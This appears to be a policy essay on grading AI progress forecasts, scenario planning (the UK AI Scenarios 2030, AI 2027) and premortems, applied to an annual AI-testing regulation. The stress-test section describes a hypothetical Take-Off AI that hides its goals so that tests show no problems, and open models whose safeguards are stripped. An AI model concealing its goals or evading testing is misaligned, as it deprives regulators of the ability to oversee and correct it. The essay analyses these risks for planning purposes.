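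Some recent forecasts have overestimated AI progress too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), another anonymous site, had graded five prominent predictions by September and counted four as misses. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The one correct prediction was of the Olympiad gold medal, which the XPT forecasters had thought so unlikely. The site deliberately picks high-profile predictions, and five is a tiny sample.

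More careful analysts have also expected too much progress. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonably good arguments that progress in 2025 would be very fast, perhaps bringing METR's 50% time horizon to 8 hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, reached a little over 2 hours.

The annual State of AI Report has the longest record. It has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018, counting 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. This self-grading is more honest than most commentary, but the 48% hit rate doesn't show whether the predictions were good. They had no probabilities attached, so readers can't tell whether they were easy or hard to get right.

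### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, made unusually specific predictions. In its scenario, AI systems take over coding and then AI research during 2027, and soon surpass people at everything. These dates were earlier than its authors' medians, the years by which they put the chance at 50%. One of them, Eli Lifland, said in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years for this to happen. The single most likely year can come well before the median because the remaining probability is spread over many later years.

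In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 with what happened and concluded that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. *AI 2027* was published about 21 months before the start of 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, those 21 months of progress would take about 32 months, which would move the events predicted for January 2027 to the end of that year.

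Progress fell further behind the scenario in some areas than in others. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would be 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. Outside forecasters surveyed that year also overestimated progress on the test, expecting 88% by December when the result was 81%. AI also sped up research less than the scenario predicted. In a randomised trial by METR, programmers took longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, with OpenAI at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

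The 65% figure depends on how the authors graded the predictions. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of those concerned compute, so the authors averaged by category instead. Progress on METR's time horizon was 104% of the predicted pace when compared with the authors' model, and 66% when compared with the graph they had published, which contained an error. In August 2026 they graded the scenario again and found that events were moving 70–90% as fast as predicted.

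### The dispute over the timeline model

A scenario can track events for a while even if the model behind its dates is poor. In June 2025, a computational physicist made that case against the AI Futures Project's original model, which was simpler than its current one: titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. The model gave about a 40% probability to a curve on which METR's 80% time horizon grows faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes *T*₀ months and each one is shorter by a fraction *α*, then *n* doublings take:

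*T*₀ × (1 − (1 − *α*)ⁿ) / *α* months

This never exceeds *T*₀/*α*, however large *n* becomes. With the model's values of *T*₀ = 4.5 months and *α* = 0.1, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it starts at 15 minutes or a billionth of a second. titotal found little justification for this curve, and showed that the model's projections fitted past data poorly when extended backwards. The critique ends with six curves that each arguably fit the measurements. Depending on the curve, superhuman AI programmers arrive anywhere from within a year to never.

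The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* conceded several errors, including a bug that had moved the result by nine months. In one version of the model, fixing the problems that titotal and another critic had found moved the median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

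The forecasters kept the accelerating curve. They argued that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. They also defended modelling itself, arguing that people who make plans have to assume something about the pace of AI, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. That seems right, and it supports using the model as one input, but it doesn't justify much confidence in the dates the model produces.

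Later measurements have ruled out some of titotal's six curves but can't settle the argument. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Fourteen months later, by Todd's account, the best models had reached 3 hours. The two fastest curves were far too high, predicting a horizon of more than a month of work by mid-2026. METR's original seven-month doubling time was too low, giving only one hour. But doubling every four months gives 2.8 hours and the disputed curve gives 2.9, so both fit the measurements. They diverge later. By 45 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release, doubling every four months gives about 600 hours, while the disputed curve reaches infinity.

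### The November 2026 revision

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later during 2025, then earlier in 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI system that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. By August his median was November 2027, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Lifland's median was January 2030, with a 10% chance that it would take until after October 2070.

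Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. A company would choose such a system alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. Previously, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of one before 2029. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

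Lifland and colleagues' main reason is METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. They then tried several simple extrapolations, most of which gave dates in the second half of 2027 or mid-2028. The runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate gave a median of February 2027.

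The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's reports about itself. METR's estimate is also uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the measured acceleration ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4-fold when METR includes other companies' models. At the low end, there would be almost no acceleration to explain. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecast dates should move earlier, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

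### Why the forecasts missed

One explanation is that forecasters extrapolated too cautiously, as Todd admits doing. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the previous year's faster trend would last, so Todd set many forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a reasonable way to handle the uncertainty, but the faster trend continued.

Todd also underestimated how quickly low benchmark scores can rise. On an S-shaped curve like the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, steady progress multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor each year. Doubling the odds raises a score from 2% to about 4%, from 10% to 18%, or from 50% to 67%. A forecaster who adds the same number of points each year therefore predicts scores that are too low until the real score gets close to 100%.

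Forecasters overestimated progress in some areas of technology, so caution doesn't fully explain their errors. The XPT superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Forecasters were also too optimistic about SWE-bench. Their errors on AI seem to come more from an acceleration that few of them expected than from a habit of underestimating change.

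The choice of questions exaggerated the forecasters' errors but doesn't fully explain them. Many questions were about benchmarks, where scores can rise quickly in the middle of the S-curve before they saturate. FrontierMath went from 40% to 94% in about nine months, so a forecaster who was nine months late would have been off by 54 points. Measuring the error in time instead of points removes this distortion, but Todd's error is still large, because the 97% score that Todd forecast for 2030 had almost been reached by September 2026. Forecasters also underestimated revenue and METR's time horizon, which have no maximum.

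Some predictions came too early because forecasters confused capability with adoption. An AI system may be able to do part of a radiologist's job years before hospitals reorganise around it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) base their outlook on this gap in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, and warn readers against treating disappointment with GPT-5 as evidence for that outlook. Their argument is about how slowly a technology changes the economy, so it can hold even if models improve quickly.

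So far, the broad economic effects fit that view. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. But revenue and the use of AI at work both grew faster than forecasters expected, so adoption hasn't been slow in every sense. And the confusion can't explain why people underestimated benchmark scores, because those questions didn't involve adoption.

### What a short record can show

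Planners have good reason, based on the past few years, to allow for AI capabilities arriving earlier than a typical forecast. Forecasters were wrong by more than a year on mathematics, so under the annual-testing plan, the regulator shouldn't skip extra checks just because the median forecast puts a dangerous capability after the next examination.

The record is much weaker evidence that today's forecasts underestimate the pace of progress. Most of the surprises come from one period of acceleration, and many forecasters have already adjusted. Todd reports forecasting more accurately after correcting for these errors at the end of 2025. Moving every forecast earlier now may therefore correct for the old bias a second time.

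A good short-term record also doesn't show whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on the risks to humanity by 2100. The next set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. If the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, the answer will be clear at least two years before the question resolves.

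## How scenarios are built and used to test plans

Planners can use scenarios to prepare for several futures without deciding which forecast of AI progress to trust. Some analysts choose a few uncertain factors, called drivers, and combine them into a small set of contrasting futures. Others write one detailed story, starting from the present and working out what would happen next at each step.

Government planners in the United States and France began using scenarios in the 1950s, as Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues recount in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014). At RAND, the strategist Herman Kahn used them to think through how a nuclear war might start and unfold. The oil company Shell adopted the method in the late 1960s. By the early 1970s, its planners had written scenarios ranging from oil producers restricting supply to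 no crisis at all, according to Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi in *Polyscene* (2026). When the 1973 oil embargo began, Shell's managers had already worked through a similar scenario, and other companies noticed.

### Building futures from drivers

In the most common kind of scenario workshop, participants start with a question, list the factors that could affect the answer and work out how those factors influence each other. They then pick the two factors that seem most uncertain and most important, and choose two extreme but plausible outcomes for each. This gives a two-by-two grid, and participants write a story for each of the four combinations. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the standard method in many fields.

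For the annual-testing plan, the drivers might be how fast capabilities grow and how many developers have them. If two companies were improving their models very quickly, the regulator might want inspectors permanently on site. If fifty companies were improving slowly, it would need a test cheap enough to run on all their models.

Two drivers leave out a lot, but the number of combinations grows quickly as analysts add more. Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research group, gives two examples. Hua and Belfield used six drivers in a study of EU competition law, which gave 486 combinations, while Kilian and colleagues used 14 in a study of AI risk, which gave more than 15 million. Analysts can't test a plan against 15 million futures, so they have to decide which to keep.

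The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) shows how one government chose its scenarios. In 2023, the office worked with more than 70 experts to choose five drivers and two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. It checked every outcome against every other and removed combinations whose outcomes didn't make sense together. That left 13, and the experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

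For the 2026 edition, the office made labour displacement a separate driver because the old drivers didn't separate how widely people use AI from what it does to jobs. It also rewrote all the scenarios and added a more positive one. The table gives each scenario's score on the six drivers, from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

| Driver | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
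|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: how far AI improves | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Distribution: how widely companies, countries and the public share in the best AI | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Security: how well people control AI and prevent misuse | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption: how widely people use AI and how much autonomy they give it | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Labour displacement: how far AI replaces workers | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
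| Global cooperation: how far countries work together on AI | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The five futures are:

- *Slow Burn.* Progress slows after 2028 because developers run short of computing power, data and ideas. Organisations give AI little autonomy, so it adds little to the economy and displaces few workers.
- *Open Frontier.* Progress slows just as much, but models that anyone can download nearly catch up with the best. Businesses benefit from cheap AI, while attackers gain more from it than defenders do.
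- *Augmented Growth.* By 2030, AI can do most tasks that a remote worker could. Allied countries agree on safety standards, people stay involved in most work, and the economy booms.
- *Transformation Economy.* AI reaches the same level, but two American companies dominate the market and employers replace staff on a large scale. UK unemployment rises to the level of a recession, and most of the profits go abroad.
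- *Take-Off.* AI systems automate AI research, and from 2029 they outperform experts at virtually every cognitive task. The leading system has hidden goals, and governments and companies in an arms race dismiss the warnings.

The Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios have the same capability score, but one has a security score of 4 and the other a score of 2. Even with a perfect forecast of capability, a planner would not know which of the two to expect.

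A capability score of 1 still means systems much better than those of 2026, but parts of the slow-progress scenarios may already be out of date. They assume AI will still struggle to produce new insights in 2030, yet by Todd's account it has already solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. Progress could still be slow in fields where computers can't check the answers. Even so, officials who want a cautious scenario should check that it doesn't assume AI less capable than what already exists.

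### How officials are told to use the scenarios

The Government Office for Science recommends three exercises. In *backcasting*, officials describe the future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. In a stress test, they run a policy through all five scenarios and note where it fails, who gains or loses and what they would have to change. They can also add a shock, such as the failure of a trusted policy. In the office's example, governments and AI companies agree on safety checks, but the checks fail because nobody can evaluate a general-purpose system for every possible use.

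The scenarios leave out any new action by the UK government. Otherwise, an official testing a new safety law might be testing it in a future where a similar law had already solved the problem.

The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios for its own planning. It assumed that AI would become highly capable, and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It then asked clinicians, regulators and others whether its versions were credible and what those versions had missed. This is a sensible way to study how advanced AI would affect hospitals, but it excludes futures in which the technology disappoints. A hospital counting on AI to make up for a staff shortage should also test its plan against Slow Burn.

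The office doesn't say how likely each scenario is. This lets departments avoid an argument over odds that they probably couldn't settle. They don't need odds for precautions that are worth taking in all five futures, but many precautions aren't. If an expensive safeguard is useful only in Take-Off, a minister needs at least a rough idea of whether the chance of Take-Off is 1% or 30%. Insurers also need a probability to price a scenario. Convergence Analysis therefore recommends scenarios as a complement to forecasting. If a plan works in some futures and fails in others, it's worth asking forecasters how likely those futures are relative to each other.

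### How AI 2027 was written

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, wrote a single story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. They wrote the period up to mid-2025 first, then each following period until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started over. Because they worked in order, they had to explain how each situation led to the next. Authors who start from a combination of drivers can more easily describe the world of 2030 without explaining how it got there.

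The scenario uses trend projections for quantities such as computing power, but a trend can't show how a president would respond to a stolen AI model. For questions like this, it draws on about 25 *tabletop exercises*, or wargames, in which people play the parts of governments, companies and sometimes the AI systems themselves. An organiser describes a situation, the players decide what to do, and the organiser works out the consequences and presents the next situation.

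A regulator could run a role-playing exercise on its plan to test models once a year. Suppose that, two months after a test that found no problems, the player in charge of a developer learns that a new internal model can break into well-defended computer networks. The next test is ten months away, a competitor is about to release a similar model, and the law doesn't require the developer to report what it has found. If several players in this position keep quiet, the regulator has found a weakness in its plan that testing more models wouldn't reveal.

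Players' choices in a game are weak evidence of what real leaders would do. Players lose nothing if they guess wrong, they may know more about AI than the people they represent, and the organiser's beliefs determine what happens after each move. Repeating the exercise with different players helps correct for the difference in knowledge, but if the same organiser runs all 25 games, the results may share that organiser's assumptions. Tabletop exercises are therefore better for discovering possible reactions than for estimating how likely they are.

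More than 100 people commented on drafts of *AI 2027*, including dozens of experts on AI governance and dozens on the technology. The authors finished an ending in which the race to build more powerful AI continues, then wrote a more hopeful one in which developers slow down. Both endings start from roughly the same premises, which draws attention to the decisions that lead to different outcomes. The authors say they recommend neither ending, though a widely read story can influence the events it describes.

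### Why a detailed story is unlikely to come true

Every step that authors add to a story makes the whole story less likely. Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole story is:

*P* = 0.8 × 0.8 × … × 0.8 = 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

If each step in a ten-step scenario had a 95% chance of happening given the steps before it, the whole scenario would have only about a 60% chance. This is an example of the *conjunction rule*, under which two events can never be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all.

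People often judge a scenario to be more likely when it includes more detail. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group how likely the Soviet Union was to invade Poland and the two countries were then to suspend relations. The second group gave the higher probability, even though an invasion of Poland was only one of the ways a suspension could come about. The invasion gave a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to imagine.

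A story about AI can have the same effect. Suppose that in the story a company automates its research, a foreign government steals the model and the president then takes control of the company. Each event seems to explain the next, so readers may grow more confident as they read, even though each added event makes the whole story less likely. Good writing makes this worse, and Kokotajlo and colleagues had the blogger Scott Alexander rewrite their material to make it engaging.

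Calling scenarios "plausible" may not prevent this mistake. Scenario planners use the word for anything that could happen, whether or not it is likely. But in a controlled experiment, Derbyshire and colleagues asked some people for extreme outcomes that were still "plausible" and others for extreme outcomes that were still "probable", and the two groups' answers didn't differ significantly. Officials who read five plausible futures with no odds attached may therefore assume that all five are fairly likely.

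Defenders of detailed stories can reply that a story can be useful without coming true. An author who writes "the government finds out" has to decide who tells it, when, and what the developer does in the meantime. If no answer is convincing, the author has found a gap in an argument that seemed sound in outline. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that writing out the full scenario made them notice questions and connections they had missed, and sometimes changed how likely they thought something was. Other people can also check specific predictions against events, which in 2025 moved more slowly than in Kokotajlo and colleagues' story.

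This is a good defence of writing stories, but it mainly helps the writers, who have to fill the gaps. Readers see only the finished version, with the gaps already filled. It also only partly defends *AI 2027*, because *AI 2027* aimed for predictive accuracy and presented its scenario as a best guess. The Government Office for Science can more easily say that its scenarios needn't come true, because it never offered them as predictions.

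Critics can misuse the conjunction rule too, by treating the probability of one story as the probability of its outcome. If a story has an 11% chance of happening, its outcome can be more likely than that, because other stories can lead to it. Under the annual-testing plan, a dangerous capability could be in use without the regulator's knowledge because a developer hid it, a routine update created it, or a customer added it. Each detailed account might be unlikely even if the regulator is quite likely to miss something. To estimate an outcome's probability, analysts have to add up the chances of all the routes to it, including those nobody has written down.

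### Whether scenario planning improves decisions

Shell's experience is the most famous evidence for scenario planning, but it is a single case that people remember because it succeeded. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes a similar case, in which a scenario about a deregulated, globalised market convinced managers at the delivery company UPS to buy a chain of more than 3,500 shops in 2001. This shows that a scenario can influence a decision, but not that companies with scenarios decide better than those without.

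The strongest study of experienced planners is by Phadnis and colleagues, who ran day-long workshops at a state transport department, an ocean port and a federal transport agency in the United States. Experts judged real investments, such as roads and rail lines, over a 30-year horizon. They gave their views before seeing any scenario and again after hearing about the whole set. At the first two workshops, they also gave their views in between, after working through one scenario.

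At the port, about 70% of the judgements changed between the start and the end of the workshop, but average confidence stayed at 81%. The scenarios apparently didn't reduce overconfidence, although supporters claim this as one of their main benefits. At the federal agency, the experts moved towards plans that would be easier to change later. The share of recommendations for the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50%, while the share for one of the more flexible options rose from 12% to 23%.

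That shift towards flexibility is encouraging because planners facing deep uncertainty would want it. But there was no control group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect. Nobody knows yet whether the new choices were better.

The workshops also showed how easily a scenario can sway experts. Phadnis and colleagues assigned experts to scenarios at random within each type of organisation. When experts changed their minds about an investment, 63% of the changes were in its favour if it was useful in their scenario, and 69% were against it if it was wasteful. The same experts might have moved the other way if they had seen a different scenario. A department that shows its staff only one vivid scenario may change their minds without giving them any evidence that this future is likely.

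Phadnis and colleagues found three earlier experiments, all with students, but these don't settle the matter. In one, business students gave wider ranges for their forecasts after using scenarios, which suggests they became less confident. In another, psychology students who used scenarios became more confident than a control group. In the third, scenarios made students less sensitive to how a question was worded, and they rated their own decisions as better.

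Scenarios can also make decisions worse. In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (2019), Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal gave some participants only a product's past sales and gave others optimistic and pessimistic scenarios as well. Those with scenarios chose production levels further from the best ones. *Why/when can scenarios be harmful for judgmental demand forecasts*, a follow-up project, reports that their forecasts were also less accurate. In two other experiments, Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues (2019) found that people made more extreme forecasts for a best or worst case if they had also seen the opposite case.

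The experiment on production levels was about the next period's sales, for which past data can be a good guide. Scenario planning is meant for long-term questions where past data is a poor guide, so the result doesn't show that scenarios harm decisions about AI policy. The result is a reason not to add scenarios to a short-term forecast that already has good data, such as a forecast of next quarter's benchmark scores.

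Reviewers have complained for years about the shortage of evidence on whether scenario planning works. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the 'black box' of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, found that most of the literature describes how to do scenario planning and asserts that it works, but rarely provides robust evidence. The European Environment Agency reviewed 52 studies and found little research on how scenarios influence policy. Evidence is hard to gather partly because "scenario planning" covers many methods. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, cite a count of 23 ways to create scenarios, few of which anyone has tested. It is also hard because a strategy can take decades to succeed or fail, and can do so for reasons unrelated to how people chose it.

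This evidence suggests that scenarios can change what experts recommend and may make them value flexibility more. We don't know whether scenarios lead to better decisions, so the main argument for using them on AI is that a plan should work in more than one future. That seems like a good enough reason to spend a few days stress-testing a plan, but not to trust the plan just because it passed.

### The futures a workshop leaves out

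A typical workshop produces three to five scenarios, as Abdelwahed and colleagues note, because people have time to write and remember only a few. The Government Office for Science reduced 32 combinations to five. Some of the other 27 made no sense, but eight passed the consistency check and were then voted down. Experts may vote for futures that seem familiar, and a plan could fail in one they rejected.

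A small change in wording may help people think of more extreme futures. In their 2025 experiment, Derbyshire and colleagues asked people about coronavirus and the British housing market. Those asked for "surprising" outcomes gave more extreme values than those asked for probable or plausible ones. Extreme answers aren't necessarily good, but a workshop can discard the poor ones later.

A computer can also search for scenarios. Abdelwahed and colleagues built a program called Polyscene that does this, and they explain it with a simplified version of Shell's problem in 1972. The analyst first describes the situation: the oil producers are united, the United States is allied with Israel, and Israel and Egypt are hostile. Next, the analyst lists possible events, what each one requires and what it changes. For example, war can break out, the United States can resupply Israel, the producers can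 impose an embargo, or their alliance can split. The analyst also writes rules that every scenario must satisfy. One rule is that an embargo can last only while the producers are united.

The program then searches for sequences of events up to a fixed length, such as war, then resupply, then an embargo, or a split among the producers followed by economic growth. Polyscene keeps one story for each different outcome it can reach and doesn't rank the stories by likelihood, so it doesn't favor familiar futures over strange ones. Language models can write scenarios too, but their stories often contradict themselves. Explicit rules can prevent these contradictions.

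Abdelwahed and colleagues tested Polyscene on past events. They gave it the relations among six countries on 1 January 2021 and allowed up to five events. Six countries form 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible combinations of wars. Polyscene produced eight scenarios, which between them put five of the 15 pairs at war. The scenarios included all three wars that had broken out among these countries by the start of 2026. In a second test, on shipping, the scenarios included the blockage of the Suez Canal in 2021 and the diversion of ships from the Red Sea in late 2023, but not the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024.

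These are good results, but the researchers wrote the rules after the events. What they knew could have influenced which countries and events they included, even if they tried to ignore it. A fairer test would be to publish a set of scenarios now and check them in 2031.

The program also can't find an event that nobody has described to it. If an analyst of the annual-testing plan lists "developer updates a model" but never thinks of "customer retrains a model", no search will produce a story in which a customer causes the failure. Automation helps find combinations that people overlook, but causes they haven't thought of still belong in Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row.

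### Testing the annual-testing plan

A stress test is more informative if the tester decides in advance what counts as failure. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (Poudyal, 2026) did this with 133 public documents from five universities in Western Australia. Poudyal wrote three scenarios for each of five areas of university life, with the AI system acting more autonomously in each successive scenario. For example, an AI system first helps a student follow a lecture, then attends in the student's place, and finally represents the student in an appeal.

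For each university and scenario, Poudyal checked whether the documents gave someone the authority to decide, with criteria, a procedure and protection for the people affected. If one essential part was missing, strengths elsewhere couldn't make up for it. The documents provided a usable answer far less often as autonomy increased, in 16 of 25 cases at the lowest level, 4 of 25 at the middle level and none at the highest. One person wrote the scenarios and scored every case, so another researcher might get different counts.

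For the annual-testing plan, failure could mean that a developer uses a dangerous capability for months without the regulator knowing. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. The table shows how much the time horizon of leading models would grow between annual examinations on three paths. The slow path uses METR's original doubling time of seven months, and the steady path uses four months. On the accelerating path, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, like the disputed curve in the AI Futures Project's old model.

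| Path | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3.3-fold | 3.3-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Steady | 8-fold | 8-fold | 8-fold |
| Sharply accelerating | 10-fold | 40-fold | 9,000-fold |

The third-year figure on the accelerating path shouldn't be taken literally, since the curve reaches infinity four months later. The first year is more useful. Growth of 8-fold and 10-fold would be hard to tell apart with current measurements, so a regulator that waited for clear evidence of acceleration would probably start the second year with the wrong timetable.

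An obvious improvement is to re-examine a developer's models when they change, as well as once a year. Poudyal's highest score for adapting to change requires both regular reviews and reviews triggered by events. If each developer had to call in the regulator whenever its best model's time horizon doubled, it would need one or two examinations a year on the slow path and three on the steady path. On the accelerating path, it would need three in the first year, five in the second and 13 in the third. If an examination takes two months, the regulator couldn't keep up in the third year, and developers would have to stop and wait or go ahead without a result.

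The government's five scenarios include ways for the plan to fail besides speed. In Open Frontier, progress is slow, but anyone can download a powerful model and remove its safeguards. The regulator could examine every leading developer on time and still miss a modified version that causes damage. In Augmented Growth, developers regularly retrain their systems on new experience, so the system in use may differ from the one that passed testing. Transformation Economy has only two leading companies, which makes frequent testing easier, but both are American, and a regulator elsewhere may have little power over them.

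Take-Off is the hardest case. The leading system hides its goals, and its reasoning is too opaque for anyone to verify, so testing it more often might only produce more results that show no problems. The US government also gets the best systems months before its allies do, so a British regulator could be carefully examining a model that the developer had already replaced.

Examinations triggered by change would therefore help on the slow and steady paths, and for a while on the accelerating one. They would be little burden if progress were slow, because developers would seldom trigger them. They wouldn't solve the problems in Open Frontier or Take-Off, where the regulator would need ways to find dangerous models outside the leading companies and the power to stop a developer from using a system that nobody can test properly. It would need to obtain that power in advance, since major laws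 take years to pass.

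## The premortem: assuming failure and explaining it

A stress test checks a plan against the futures its authors thought of. The people who know the plan best can often name other ways for it to fail, but they may keep their doubts to themselves. McDermott (2023) describes a class taught by the psychologist Gary Klein, who gave the audience time to read the agenda and then asked for questions or comments. Nobody spoke, though McDermott had noticed oddities in the order of events. The silence was part of Klein's lesson on the premortem, which he designed to get people to voice such doubts.

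### Klein's procedure

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes an exercise that begins once the team knows the plan. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly, and the team explains why. In an ordinary review, pointing out a weakness can look disloyal because it amounts to predicting that colleagues' work will fail. In a premortem, everyone has already assumed the failure, so people get credit for spotting something the others missed.

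Each person then spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of for the failure. Klein especially wants the reasons people wouldn't normally mention for fear of being impolitic. At one very large company, an executive wrote that a billion-dollar environmental project had "failed" because interest waned when the CEO retired. Writing alone also stops the first speaker from steering everyone else. *Premortem*, by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, cites a meta-analysis which found that people produce fewer unique ideas when they brainstorm in groups than when they work alone.

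Next, the leader goes round the room, starting with the project manager. Each person reads out one reason that nobody has mentioned yet, and they continue until the leader has recorded every reason. A quiet junior employee therefore gets as many turns as a talkative senior one. Klein doesn't explain why the manager goes first, but others probably find it easier to criticise a plan after the person in charge has done so.

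During a premortem on software for military planners, a team member who had said nothing in the long kickoff meeting pointed out that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut, which they had been reluctant to mention, and the team adopted it.

After the session, the project manager reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan. Klein adds that the exercise makes people quicker to notice early signs of trouble once the project starts.

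### The 30% claim

Klein based the premortem on *prospective hindsight*, imagining that a future event has already happened. He wrote that 1989 research by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that this "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". People who recommend premortems often repeat the figure.

*The premortem*, an online review of the research, points out that this misstates the result. People gave about 30% more reasons for an outcome when they treated it as certain than when they treated it as possible. Mitchell and her colleagues didn't assess how good the reasons were, so they couldn't have shown that people identified the correct ones more often. If a team lists 13 reasons instead of 10, the extra three might save the project or be trivial.

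A premortem asks people to treat failure as certain and to imagine that it has already happened. The experiment also tested these two things separately, and certainty mattered more. When people treated the outcome as certain, their explanations were longer and relied more on specific episodes. A leader who softens "the plan has failed" to "the plan might fail" may therefore lose most of the effect.

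### Whether people find better reasons

Even the advantage in the number of reasons depends on which method the premortem is compared with. In 2017, researchers at Michigan Technological University ran two experiments comparing premortems with asking people to imagine the worst case. Among 72 people who evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, the number of reasons and solutions didn't differ significantly between the methods. Among 82 people who evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan, those doing a premortem gave more reasons. In both experiments, the two methods led people to different kinds of reasons, so a team with time for both might learn something from each.

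The best evidence on quality comes from Gallop, Willy and Bischoff, who tested 101 experienced programme managers and engineers in 2016. They randomly assigned the participants to teams of four to six and trained each team in either premortems or brainstorming. Each team then had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes to the same plan, which was to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously used only a contact fuse.

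Senior academics scored the results without knowing which method a team had used. A risk counted as high quality if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility. According to *The premortem*, the premortem teams found significantly more of these risks and recommended better changes. The plan was based on a real project, and the premortem teams were also better at finding the serious risks that the original planners had missed.

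This was a much stronger test than counting reasons, but it was small. The 101 participants worked in teams of four to six, so there were at most 25 teams. Because teammates influence each other, the study provides less evidence than 101 independent participants would. The abstract of Gallop's dissertation, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, reports that premortems were superior in "three of the hypothesis tests", which suggests other tests showed no clear advantage.

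The researchers also chose a project that had run into trouble. Teams doing a premortem list reasons for failure even when the plan is sound, so they may spend money fixing problems that were never going to occur. This experiment couldn't measure how often that happens. A fuller test would include some plans that had succeeded.

### Whether people become less overconfident

In several experiments, premortems lowered confidence. In 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, each using one of five methods. Assuming that the plan had failed reduced confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone.

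Keysor and colleagues found something similar with 53 students and a university's plan to make everyone change their password after a security breach. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined that it had succeeded or who did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, doing the premortem in a group rather than alone made no significant difference, though a study that small could easily miss a modest one.

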